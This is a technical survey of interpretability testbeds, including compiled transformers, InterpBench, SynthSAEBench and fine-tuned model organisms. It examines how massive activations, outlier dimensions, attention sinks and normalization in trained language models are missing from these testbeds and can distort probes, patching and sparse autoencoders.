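# Massive activations, attention sinks and other structure that synthetic interpretability testbeds leave out

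## Transformers, interpretability methods and known-answer testbeds

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at every position, a probability for each token that might come next. During training, an optimizer repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, which number in the billions in a large model, to improve these predictions. Nobody decides what any single weight should do, so interpretability research tries to work out afterwards what the trained network computes. To check their methods, researchers have built testbeds, which are networks or datasets whose inner workings they know because they put them there. Testbeds are much tidier than trained models, and how much that matters depends on how transformers work and what each method measures.

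### Inside a transformer

For each token the network keeps a vector, hundreds of numbers long in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream and treat it as a running sum. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Each layer then reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Attention layers bring in information from other positions; feed-forward layers, or MLPs, work on one position at a time. At the end the vector is

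$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum (\text{attention outputs}) + \sum (\text{MLP outputs}),$$

and a last matrix, the unembedding, turns it into one score per vocabulary token, the token's logit. Because layers only ever add, whatever an early layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer writes its negative. An early layer that writes one huge number can therefore leave it there for most of the network's depth.

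An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a score $s_{ij}$ against each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

The head's output is the weighted average of the vectors it reads from those positions. These weights are positive and sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. A head that copies the most recent name, for example, must still attend to something in a text without names. Many models start every input with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, and attending to it is harmless because it is the same in every text. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles short programs into transformer weights. Its programming language lets a head select no token, but softmax does not, so Lindner,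 Kramár and colleagues made the BOS token compulsory and had the head attend to it whenever no other token qualified.

In current models no layer reads the residual stream raw. A normalization step first rescales a copy of the vector, by LayerNorm or by the simpler RMSNorm:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\text{rms}(x)} \odot \gamma.$$

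Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own coordinates, $\text{rms}(x)$ is the square root of their mean square, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants, one per coordinate ($\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate). Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, points out that one can fold the centring and the constants into neighbouring weights. The division remains, and it makes each output coordinate depend on all the input coordinates. Suppose a vector has 768 coordinates, all of size 1, so that its root mean square is 1. If one coordinate changes to 1,000, the root mean square rises to about 36, and the next layer receives the other 767 coordinates at about a thirty-sixth of their former size.

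### What the methods measure

A linear probe tests whether an activation carries a given piece of information. The researcher collects activations $x$ at some layer for many inputs, labels each input (as a positive or negative review, for example), and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the sign of $w \cdot x + b$ predicts the label. High accuracy on new inputs shows that a linear rule can recover the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. The vector $w$ is a candidate for the direction along which the model represents sentiment. Researchers often compare such directions by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

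Researchers use attribution methods to find the parts of the network responsible for a particular output. Direct logit attribution, which takes the least computation of these methods, relies on the final vector being a running sum of component outputs. A token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the token's unembedding vector $u$, so a component with output $f$ contributes $f \cdot u$, and the contributions add up to the logit. If there is a normalization step before the unembedding, this works only with the divisor fixed at its value in that run. The contributions still add up, but they no longer give even the direct effect of deleting a component, because the deletion would change the divisor for all the others.

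Activation patching is an experiment on the running model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved value and let the rest of the network run. They measure how far this moves the logits from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for many activations maps where the model handles the landmark.

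Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs that activation. The two tests can give different results. If the behaviour requires two components to both be right, corrupting either one breaks the output, but restoring only one doesn't fix it. The results hold only for the kind of prompts that the researcher chose.

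A full sweep costs a run of the model for every activation, which is impractical in large networks. Attribution patching estimates the same quantities from a gradient:

$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{saved}} - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

where $m$ is the output measure (the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", for instance) and $a$ is the activation in the unpatched run. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield scores for every connection between components, according to Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The estimate is a straight-line extrapolation, good where $m$ changes in proportion to $a$ over the whole step and bad where it bends. Softmax bends and so does normalization. When one attention score stands ten above its only rival, the rival's weight is about 0.00005, and raising its score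 by one lifts the weight to just 0.0001. The gradient at that point is close to zero, even if the actual patch would reverse the order of the two.

Probes and attribution start from something the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding directions that nobody has named yet. The idea behind it is that a model represents far more features (properties of the input) than its vectors have coordinates, each feature as a direction, with few of them active at once. The SAE takes an activation $a$ and computes

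$$f = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each entry of $f$ is a latent, and each latent owns one direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The rebuilt activation $\hat{a}$ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each scaled by its latent's value, plus a fixed offset. Training minimizes the reconstruction loss $\|a - \hat{a}\|^2$ together with a term that rewards sparsity. In the older design that term is $\lambda \sum |f_j|$, a charge on the total size of the latents. A TopK SAE needs no such charge, because it keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

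The usual score for an SAE is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|a - \hat{a}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|a - \bar{a}\|^2},$$

with $\bar{a}$ the mean activation. An FVU of 0.05 means that the SAE explains 95% of the variance. The score weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and the direction along which they vary most is the first principal component, PC1. If PC1 carries a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

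$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}},$$

where content FVU is the unexplained fraction of everything outside PC1. Suppose $w_1$ is 0.99 and an SAE rebuilds PC1 perfectly but loses 30% of the rest. Its FVU comes out at 0.003, which looks close to perfect. The supposition is not far-fetched: Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found $w_1$ between 0.70 and 0.999 in the middle layers of ten language models.

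### Testing where the answer is known

None of these methods comes with a way to check its results. Suppose patching identifies four heads as the circuit for a task, meaning the set of components that together carry it out. Checking this would require knowing the true circuit, which is what the experiment was meant to find. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) describe two ways around this problem in *InterpBench*. Researchers can use qualitative evidence, such as circuits worked out by hand, but this takes a lot of work and may be unreliable. Or they can build a network whose circuit they already know. Some testbeds are compiled transformers, whose weights are written by a program. Others are networks trained under constraints that force them to use a chosen circuit. For SAEs, researchers can generate artificial activations from a known list of directions. Lindner and colleagues compare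 interpretability without such aids to inventing a microscope lens with no familiar shape to point it at.

A testbed with known answers can reveal failures that no score on a trained model would. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests several SAE designs on the artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). A TopK SAE with 20 active latents explained 89.7% of the variance. A BatchTopK SAE, which applies the same rule across a whole batch of activations, explained 89.1% with 100 active latents. But the average cosine similarity between a true direction and its nearest learned one was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The two SAEs would have looked equally good on a language model, because this similarity can't be computed when the true directions are unknown.

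Hardly anyone defends the simple inference that a method which finds the right answer on a testbed can be trusted on a real model. Lindner and colleagues want evaluations on compiled models treated as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation", and Gupta and colleagues see the unrealistic weights of compiled transformers as a concrete threat to any evaluation that relies on them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the more careful inference that an SAE design which fails on their data has little chance of working on a language model, because the data satisfy by construction the assumption on which SAEs rest.

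They go further and conclude that performance on the benchmark transfers, since several patterns familiar from SAEs on language models reappear on their data. However, they concede in an appendix that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns" which they have not modelled. The patterns cannot settle whether performance transfers, because their reappearance suggests that correlation, hierarchy and overlap among features, all of which the dataset has, are enough to produce them. Something the dataset leaves out could still cause problems in real networks without changing the benchmark results.

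The positive inference fails when a method's result depends on a property of the network that the testbed lacks. The test never exercises that dependence, so a pass doesn't show what the method does when the property is present. Direct logit attribution is an example. In a network without normalization, each contribution equals the component's direct effect on the logit by algebra, so a perfect score is certain. In a network with normalization, the divisor varies, and the error depends on how much the component changes it. Testing more networks without normalization would not help determine the size of that error. Similarly, total and content FVU nearly agree where no direction dominates, so the score looks sound.

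The negative version also has a weakness, though a smaller one. It assumes that the testbed is easier than the real model in every respect that matters to the method, but Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that some methods might rely on features of real models that compiled models lack. A method that failed on the testbed for that reason could still work on the real model.

### Nuisance structure

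Trained transformers have five main kinds of structure that testbeds may leave out. A massive activation is a single residual-stream value thousands of times the typical size, found at a fixed coordinate on only a few tokens. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose scale is far larger than that of the others across many tokens. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives most of a head's attention but contributes little content. Dense directions are active on most tokens. The SAE latents that capture them are called dense latents and are active on more than a tenth of tokens. Normalization, the only one of the five that designers add deliberately, makes each coordinate's effect depend on the size of all the others.

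Any of these counts as nuisance structure for a given interpretability method if it disturbs that method. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% when they left out the first position. An SAE trained on all positions in that model therefore has to handle a direction that would hardly appear in the inputs to a probe on later tokens.

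The term also doesn't mean that the model could do without the structure. Delisle and Tan cite work that traced massive activations to individual weights in early MLPs, and removing those weights can severely degrade the model. The results for normalization are more mixed. When Heimersheim froze every normalization divisor in GPT-2 small at once, the model broke beyond repair. When he removed the normalization layers gradually while continuing to train the model, it ended up running without any of them, with slightly worse predictions. A researcher who deletes a structure to make a method work may therefore end up studying a damaged model, or a different one. Where possible, removing the structure from the method's input and leaving the network unchanged avoids this problem.

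Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the missing structure matters, and they support different conclusions. A testbed's specification establishes what its makers built in, but not whether leaving a structure out does any harm. Measurements of trained models show how large and widespread a structure is, but a large value in the residual stream does not necessarily cause a method to make errors. Theory and controlled training runs can explain when a structure forms, and so whether a testbed would acquire it under different training, though an explanation that holds for a small network may not hold for a large one. Showing that a structure causes a method's error requires running the method with the structure present and with it removed, and checking that the removal changed nothing else that affects the method. Comparing results on synthetic and real networks is the most direct test of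 whether testbed results carry over to real networks. A gap between them shows that something is missing, but identifying what is missing requires adding a candidate structure to the testbed and finding that the gap closes.

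## What the testbeds contain, read from their specifications

Each testbed has a published description of how it was built, so anyone can check it for the five kinds of structure without running a network. This is easiest for compiled transformers, where a program sets every weight. The more of a testbed is trained, the more often its description leaves unclear whether a given structure is present.

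### Compiled transformers

Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues, starts from a program in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation acts on each position separately, as an MLP does. For each position, a select operation marks the positions that meet a condition, and an aggregate operation averages a value over them. Together, these two operations act as an attention head. Tracr turns the program into a graph and computes which values each variable can take. It then translates each operation into a hand-made MLP or attention-head block and assigns the blocks to layers. To build the residual stream, it gives each variable its own orthogonal subspace, which no other variable may use anywhere in the network. Finally, it writes the weight matrices for a standard decoder-only transformer without layer norms.

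Their running example, `frac_prevs`, computes at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The first of the program's three lines marks every "x" with a 1, the second selects all positions up to the current one, and the third averages the marks over those positions. The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 coordinates, 12 of which hold the input embeddings: one for each possible token (including BOS), one for each possible position, and one that always equals 1. The other two hold the marks and the answer. Given BOS followed by x, a, c, x, the first MLP writes a 1 into the marks coordinate at both x's. The second attention layer then writes the answers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The remaining two layers do nothing and exist only because the architecture alternates attention with MLPs.

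No value in this stream is larger than 1, so the model has neither massive activations nor outlier dimensions. A program that computed large numbers would have to store them, but those numbers would be part of the program's documented content.

The model does contain clean versions of some structures found in trained models. The constant coordinate is a direction that is active on every token and shares its coordinate with nothing else. It is documented as supplying bias terms to the MLPs and helping heads find the BOS token. Exactly one position coordinate is 1 at each token, so a probe could read position without error.

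BOS serves as an attention sink that receives either almost all of a compiled head's attention or almost none. When the compiler builds a head that should attend to BOS by default, it gives each qualifying position a score of 1, BOS 1/2 and every other position 0, then multiplies all the scores by 100. If one position qualifies, BOS scores 50 lower than that position and receives a weight of about $e^{-50}$, or $2 \times 10^{-22}$. If none qualifies, BOS scores 50 higher than every other position and receives practically all the weight.

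But BOS doesn't always act as a sink in these models. RASP has an operation that counts the positions meeting a condition, and Tracr implements it by giving BOS the same attention score as those positions. If $w$ positions meet the condition, the weight on BOS is $1/(1+w)$, and the next MLP computes $w$ from that weight. The model that Lindner and colleagues compiled to sort numbers uses this count to find where each number belongs, so a researcher who dismissed attention to BOS as contentless would miss the main computation.

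The large score gaps also make compiled models harder to interpret than trained ones with some methods. A gap of ten between attention scores is enough to make attribution patching give misleading results, and here the gap is 50. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) present *TracrBench*, a collection of 121 RASP programs with their compiled weights. They argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, which seems plausible for most methods but doubtful for gradient-based ones. They also warn against using the collection to develop methods, since its weights differ greatly from trained weights in sparsity and matrix rank.

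Leaving out normalization allows a coordinate to have an absolute meaning. In the example above, the answer is 1/2 both at the "a" and at the last "x". If RMSNorm, with every $\gamma$ equal to 1, were inserted just before the output, these answers would differ. At the "a" the vector contains three 1s and the 1/2, so its root mean square is $\sqrt{3.25/14} \approx 0.48$ and the answer becomes 1.04. At the "x" the vector has a fourth 1, the mark, and the answer becomes 0.91. Lindner and colleagues call it straightforward to extend Tracr to other transformer implementations by rewriting only the final step. This looks optimistic for an implementation with normalization, because the network would also have to hold the divisor constant or correct for its changes.

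### Compressing a compiled model

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing them. They froze all the weights and trained a single matrix $W$, which maps the residual stream into fewer dimensions whenever a layer writes to it and back again whenever a layer reads from it. The compressed model was trained to match the original's output and the output of each layer. For `frac_prevs`, 6 dimensions worked about as well as the original 14. With 8 dimensions, $W$ mostly represented the marks, the answer and the "x" token in separate dimensions. It dropped the other letters, which the task doesn't require, and packed the positions into overlapping directions.

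Compression adds superposition, the sharing of dimensions among features. It adds no normalization, and Lindner and colleagues do not report whether any coordinate acquires an unusual scale. They acknowledge that the compiler's annotations no longer describe a compressed model exactly, which weakens them as ground truth. Their compressed sorting model had nearly perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8. The original used a separate coordinate for each possible target position of a number, while the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single number.

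They list several other limits of compiled models. RASP allows only binary attention patterns and cannot express a circuit that merely raises the probability of a token, as many circuits in language models do. Features also line up with coordinates, which makes the models easy to read by inspection. Rotating the residual stream would hide this alignment but would not add the missing structure.

### Learned weights around a chosen circuit

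InterpBench keeps the known circuit but replaces the hand-made weights with learned ones. Gupta and colleagues use a compiled Tracr model as the specification for training a new transformer, which must carry out the same computation in assigned heads and MLPs. Each head in the compiled model is matched to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer, and each MLP is matched to the MLP in the same layer.

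The training uses activation patching. Both models run on one input, but one component of the compiled model and its counterpart in the new network take the values they had on a second input. The loss penalizes the new network if its output then differs from the compiled model's. Earlier researchers had used this procedure, called interchange intervention training, but it never patches components that correspond to nothing in the circuit, so the network can compute part of the answer there. Gupta and colleagues prevented this with a second loss, which penalizes wrong outputs when those spare components are patched. A third loss trains the network to give the right output when nothing is patched.

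The collection contains 86 very small models. Most carry out a compiled program, such as removing repeated tokens or flagging spam words, and have at most four heads per layer. One carries out a simplified version of a circuit from GPT-2 small that picks the right name to complete a sentence about two people. This model has six layers of four heads and a residual stream of 64 coordinates. Gupta and colleagues trained the networks for the 16 main programs until they passed both kinds of intervention test on every validation input.

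The paper does not state whether the models use normalization or a BOS token. The compiled models that supply the correct outputs for training need BOS, so the inputs to most of the trained models probably begin with it too. The paper also reports no measurements of sinks, massive activations or outlier dimensions.

The training procedure doesn't rule these structures out. Swapping a component's value for its value on another input has no effect if the two values are the same. A spare component could therefore write a constant vector of any size into the stream without being penalized. A large value at the first position that is the same for every text would pass both intervention tests.

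Gupta and colleagues note that spare components can contribute constants, and their checks suggest that some do. In the model that subtracts the fraction of closing tokens from the fraction of opening ones, replacing each spare component's output with its average did not change the model's output. Replacing it with zero did, and the median spare component changed the output on 75% of inputs. In the other 15 main models the median was zero, although several had a few spare components with sizeable effects. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that researchers widely regard replacing activations with zero as unreliable. Either way, at least one of these networks seems to have acquired bias-like structure that nobody specified.

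Gupta and colleagues measured two other properties to assess realism. First, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to compare the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix with that in a network trained normally on the same task. The divergence was 0.16 for their model and 6.87 for the compiled one. Second, they ran ACDC, an algorithm that searches for a circuit by removing connections that have little effect on the output, and measured how accurate each network remained without the parts ACDC rejected. Over a range of thresholds, the accuracy of their models had a correlation of 0.80 with that of normally trained networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled models, averaged over five tasks. Networks trained without the second loss, whose circuits are wrong, did slightly better on both measures. Gupta and colleagues consider those differences too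 small to support a substantial claim.

Both comparisons judge realism against a small network trained on a single algorithmic task. A network that passes them has weights that look learned, but it may still lack structure found in language models. Gupta and colleagues describe their models as "realistic for their size" and choose not to evaluate SAEs on them because each model has too few features.

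### Synthetic activations

SAE research often uses testbeds without a transformer. In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues introduced toy models of superposition, in which a tiny network compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions and tries to reconstruct it. In the basic setting, the features are independent, and each is zero most of the time and takes a random positive value otherwise. The compressed vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by its feature's value. The model has no tokens, no attention, and no normalization layer between the compressed vector and the readout.

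SynthSAEBench keeps the idea of summing directions and enlarges everything else. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate each activation as

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ its strength (zero if it does not fire) and $b$ a fixed bias. To decide which features fire, they draw one number per feature from a correlated normal distribution and compare it with a threshold that yields the intended firing rate. A feature that fires receives a random strength. Features also form a hierarchy, in which a child can fire only when its parent does, siblings exclude one another, and a child's strength scales with its parent's.

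The standard configuration, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. The most frequent feature fires on 40% of samples and the rarest on 0.05%, though the hierarchy introduces small errors in these rates. Mean strength falls only from 5 for the most frequent feature to 4 for the rarest. The activations have a mean length of 28 with a standard deviation of 5. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose these two figures to match layer 10 of Pythia-160m, a small language model. This match does not constrain the directions of the activations, which could spread over all 768 dimensions or vary mostly along one.

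In SynthSAEBench-16k they spread widely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not report how much of the variance a single feature carries, but a rough calculation from their settings gives the answer. The most frequent feature has strength 5 with probability 0.4 and zero otherwise, so its variance is about

$$5^2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 6.$$

The mean squared length of an activation is $28^2 + 5^2 = 809$, and subtracting the squared length of the average activation leaves a total variance of roughly 770. The feature accounts for 0.8% of this. Overlap with the thousands of other features adds about 1 to the variance along its direction, raising its share to 0.9%. No single feature accounts for more than about 1% of the variance, provided that features are nearly orthogonal and fire independently. They are not quite independent, so a combination of correlated features could account for somewhat more.

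By comparison, PC1 carried at least 70% in the middle layers that Delisle and Tan measured. For the most frequent synthetic feature to carry 70%, its strength would have to rise from 5 to nearly 90, with everything else unchanged. Users can supply their own distribution of strengths to do this, but the standard benchmark has no feature that strong.

Massive activations are impossible at these vector lengths, because no coordinate can exceed the length of the whole vector. The feature directions are random, so a typical coordinate has a size of about $28/\sqrt{768} \approx 1$, and no coordinate stands out as an outlier dimension.

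The synthetic activations do include dense directions, in a simple form. Firing rates follow a power law whose exponent implies that about 15 features fire on more than a tenth of samples. Each of these features has a known direction and an ordinary strength. The bias is the same in every activation and has a length of only 0.5, so an SAE can absorb it into its own fixed offset without using a latent.

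Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that, without knowing the true features of language models, they cannot know how to set the number of features or the levels of correlation, hierarchy and superposition. But the variance along the leading direction is easier to set, because a researcher can measure it in a trained model without identifying any features.

### Fine-tuned model organisms

Another kind of testbed, the model organism, is a finished language model that researchers have trained further to show a particular behaviour, so that others can test whether their methods uncover it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 of them from OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it for *The Model Organism Lottery*. Some treat eight false claims about baking cakes as true, some favour Italian food whenever the conversation turns to food, and some bring up submarines whenever it turns to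 the military.

Such a model keeps the original's architecture, including its normalization layers. It presumably also keeps most of the original's massive activations, sinks and dense directions, since fine-tuning adjusts existing weights and doesn't require removing them. Szablewski and colleagues did not measure this.

The ground truth is much weaker here, however, because the researchers know which behaviour they trained but not which heads carry it out or which directions represent it. A method can score well by naming submarines, and nobody can check whether it found the mechanism. Failures are also hard to diagnose. Szablewski and colleagues tried SAEs, found little valid signal and left them out of the main results. On SynthSAEBench, a researcher could look for the reason by comparing the latents with the true directions. Here, a poor result could come from a dominant direction in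 the activations, from the way the SAE was used, or from a behaviour that has no direction of its own.

Fine-tuning also adds artificial structure. Earlier work had found that the average difference in activations between a narrowly fine-tuned model and its original often reveals the planted behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues compared seven training procedures, ranging from fine-tuning only on examples of the behaviour to mixing the behaviour into OLMo's original preference-training data. They adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. How easily the methods found it still varied widely with the procedure, and models from the more realistic, integrated training were often harder to interpret. A method that succeeds on a model organism has therefore coped with the normalization and whatever else the original model contained, but it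 may have succeeded because the planted behaviour was unusually easy to detect.

The table compares the testbeds. "Clean" means that the testbed contains a tidy version of the structure, with a known role. "Absent" means only that the testbed was built without the structure, not that leaving it out harms any method.

| Testbed | Known answer | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions | Attention sink | Dense directions | Normalization |
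|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr and TracrBench | Whole program | Absent, unless the program computes huge values | Absent, with the same exception | Clean: BOS as fallback | Clean: constant coordinate | Absent |
| Compressed Tracr | Program, no longer exact | Not reported | Not reported | Probably clean | Not reported | Absent |
| InterpBench | Circuit of heads and MLPs | Not reported; training permits them | Not reported; training permits them | Not reported | Not reported; some constant contributions likely | Not stated |
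| Toy superposition data | Feature directions and values | Absent | Absent | Absent: no attention | Absent when features are sparse | Absent |
| SynthSAEBench-16k | Feature directions and values | Absent | Absent | Absent: no attention | Clean: about 15 frequent features and a small bias | Absent |
| Model organisms | Planted behaviour only | Probably inherited | Probably inherited | Probably inherited | Probably inherited | Present |

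## Measurements of trained models: massive activations, outlier dimensions and attention sinks

Anyone with a model's weights can run it on a text and record every residual-stream value and attention weight. In most open-weight language models, a few residual-stream values are thousands of times larger than the rest, and most attention heads put a large share of their attention on the first token.

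The literature often uses one name for both massive activations, which occur on a few tokens, and outlier dimensions, which are large on many tokens. Researchers can keep massive activations out of a dataset by dropping those few tokens, but this doesn't remove outlier dimensions.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value whose size is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median in its layer. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, each layer holds about 40,000 values, and at most four of them are massive. In one layer, the four largest sizes are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, the hundredth largest is 10.6, and the median is 0.2.

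These values are always at the same two coordinates, 1415 and 2533. They occur on the first token and on the first full stop or line break, so a text without a full stop or line break has only two of them. In LLaMA2-13B the coordinates are 2100 and 4743, and only the first token carries the values, whatever word it is. Massive activations in Mixtral-8x7B reach 7,100 and also occur on other punctuation marks and on words such as "and" and "of".

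In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear suddenly in the output of layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that they emerge within one layer and then keep a stable direction. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that an early MLP in LLaMA-3.2-1B produces them when a single coordinate of its input is large.

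LLaMA2-7B's hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, so a single value of 2,622 makes RMSNorm divide every coordinate of that token's vector by at least $2622/\sqrt{4096} \approx 41$. After normalization, the first token's vector is close to zero except at the two massive coordinates.

The massive values also hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. To test whether the model depends on them, Sun and colleagues overwrote them at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run. They then measured perplexity. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among five tokens. Setting the massive activations to zero raised the perplexity of LLaMA2-13B on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729 and lowered its average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests from 72% to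 37.5%, about what guessing would give. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did not hurt performance.

Setting the massive activations to their averages over other texts also did no damage, so the model depends on the values being present but not on their small differences between texts. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, constants that the network adds regardless of its input. Interpretability researchers can therefore treat the values as constants without losing much that the model uses.

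Not all models depend on their massive activations. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated both tests on 18 models. With a BOS token at the start of each text, they found massive activations in every model except OLMo-2-7B. Replacing the values with their averages was harmless in every model, but the effect of setting them to zero varied widely. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9 to 6,249 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, from 5 to 26,000,000 in Mistral-7B, and only from 30.4 to 30.6 in GPT-2. In OPT-6.7B it did not change. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would get worse, though the damage tended to be greater in models whose largest values rise abruptly in the first layers and then stay flat.

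Changing the massive activations may have done little harm to some models because a later layer wrote them again. Owen and colleagues changed the values only at the first layer where they appeared. Falcon-2-11B, for example, builds its largest values in several steps over the middle layers, and its perplexity rose only from 4.9 to 5.3. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) give this explanation some support in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. They found that Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B develop massive activations in more than one stage, and that blocking a single stage removed only part of their effect.

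Which tokens carry massive activations can also depend on whether the text includes a BOS token, and where. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, ran Mistral-7B on a text without BOS and found massive activations on the first full stop but not on the first token. When they put BOS at the start, the massive activations appeared on BOS instead of the full stop. When they inserted BOS after the full stop, both tokens had them. Two researchers studying the same sentence in the same model can therefore record very different activations at the full stop if only one of them uses software that adds BOS.

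In Gemma-7B and the two Gemma 2 models that Owen and colleagues tested, massive activations appear only when BOS is present. Leaving out BOS to study these models without massive activations would also change much else about them. Without BOS, the perplexity of Gemma-2-9B on Wikipedia text rises from 6.4 to 123, and Gemma-7B stops working altogether.

Fine-tuning mostly preserves massive activations. Sun and colleagues found them at largely the same positions and sizes in the chat versions of LLaMA2 and Mistral as in the original models, although the chat version of Mixtral had lost those on line breaks. Model organisms made by fine-tuning should therefore inherit any massive activations in their base model. The OLMo2-1B organisms of Szablewski and colleagues may have none, since the 7B version of OLMo 2 is the only model in which Owen and colleagues found no massive activations.

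### Outlier dimensions

Researchers discovered outlier dimensions earlier, in BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words. Unlike current models, BERT normalizes the residual stream itself after each layer, using a learned scale and offset for every coordinate. Kovaleva and colleagues reported in 2021 that these scales and offsets are unusually large at the same few coordinates in layer after layer. They called these coordinates outlier dimensions, so the original definition was based on weights, not activations.

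Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) replicated the finding in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*. BERT-base has two outlier dimensions, 308 and 381. The researchers disabled them by setting the scale and offset at both coordinates to zero in all 12 layers, which changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. Disabling two random coordinates had no effect. Some coordinates with large constants did not matter, so the researchers count a coordinate as an outlier dimension only if it is also at least five times more damaging to disable.

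Their edit erases the coordinate from BERT's residual stream for every token. In a current model, the same edit would hide the coordinate only from the layers that read the edited copies, and the stream would still carry it. How much the model needs the coordinate also depends on when researchers remove it. Kovaleva and colleagues had found that BERT recovers fully if they disable the outliers before fine-tuning.

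Puccetti and colleagues link the outliers to word frequency. They ran BERT on Wikipedia text and compared the size of the value at each outlier coordinate with how often the token occurs in the training data. The correlation was much higher than at random coordinates. For dimension 381, it peaked in the middle layers, where disabling the dimension also did the most damage. For dimension 308, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, but disabling the dimension did the most damage in the late ones. BERT predicted common tokens too often and rare ones too seldom when both dimensions were disabled.

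They found no outlier dimensions in a transformer trained on protein sequences or in one trained on audio, and suggest this could be because both have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. These models differ from BERT in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence for the frequency explanation. If that explanation is right, a small testbed with a dozen equally common tokens would be unlikely to develop outlier dimensions, even if its weights were learned.

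GPT-2 also has outlier dimensions. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), a survey by the AI safety company Conjecture, showed part of GPT-2 small's residual stream token by token. One strongly positive and one strongly negative coordinate stood out across the tokens and layers.

Whether outlier dimensions and massive activations overlap depends on how outlier dimensions are defined. Sun and colleagues used a definition from research on compressing models, by which a coordinate is an outlier if its values exceed 6 on more than 6% of tokens in more than a quarter of the layers, for almost every text. They found 10 such coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them carried massive activations. But they also mention earlier work that found an outlier in the normalization weights of LLaMA2-13B at coordinate 2100, one of the two coordinates that carry massive activations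 in that model. A definition based on weights can therefore pick out both kinds of structure.

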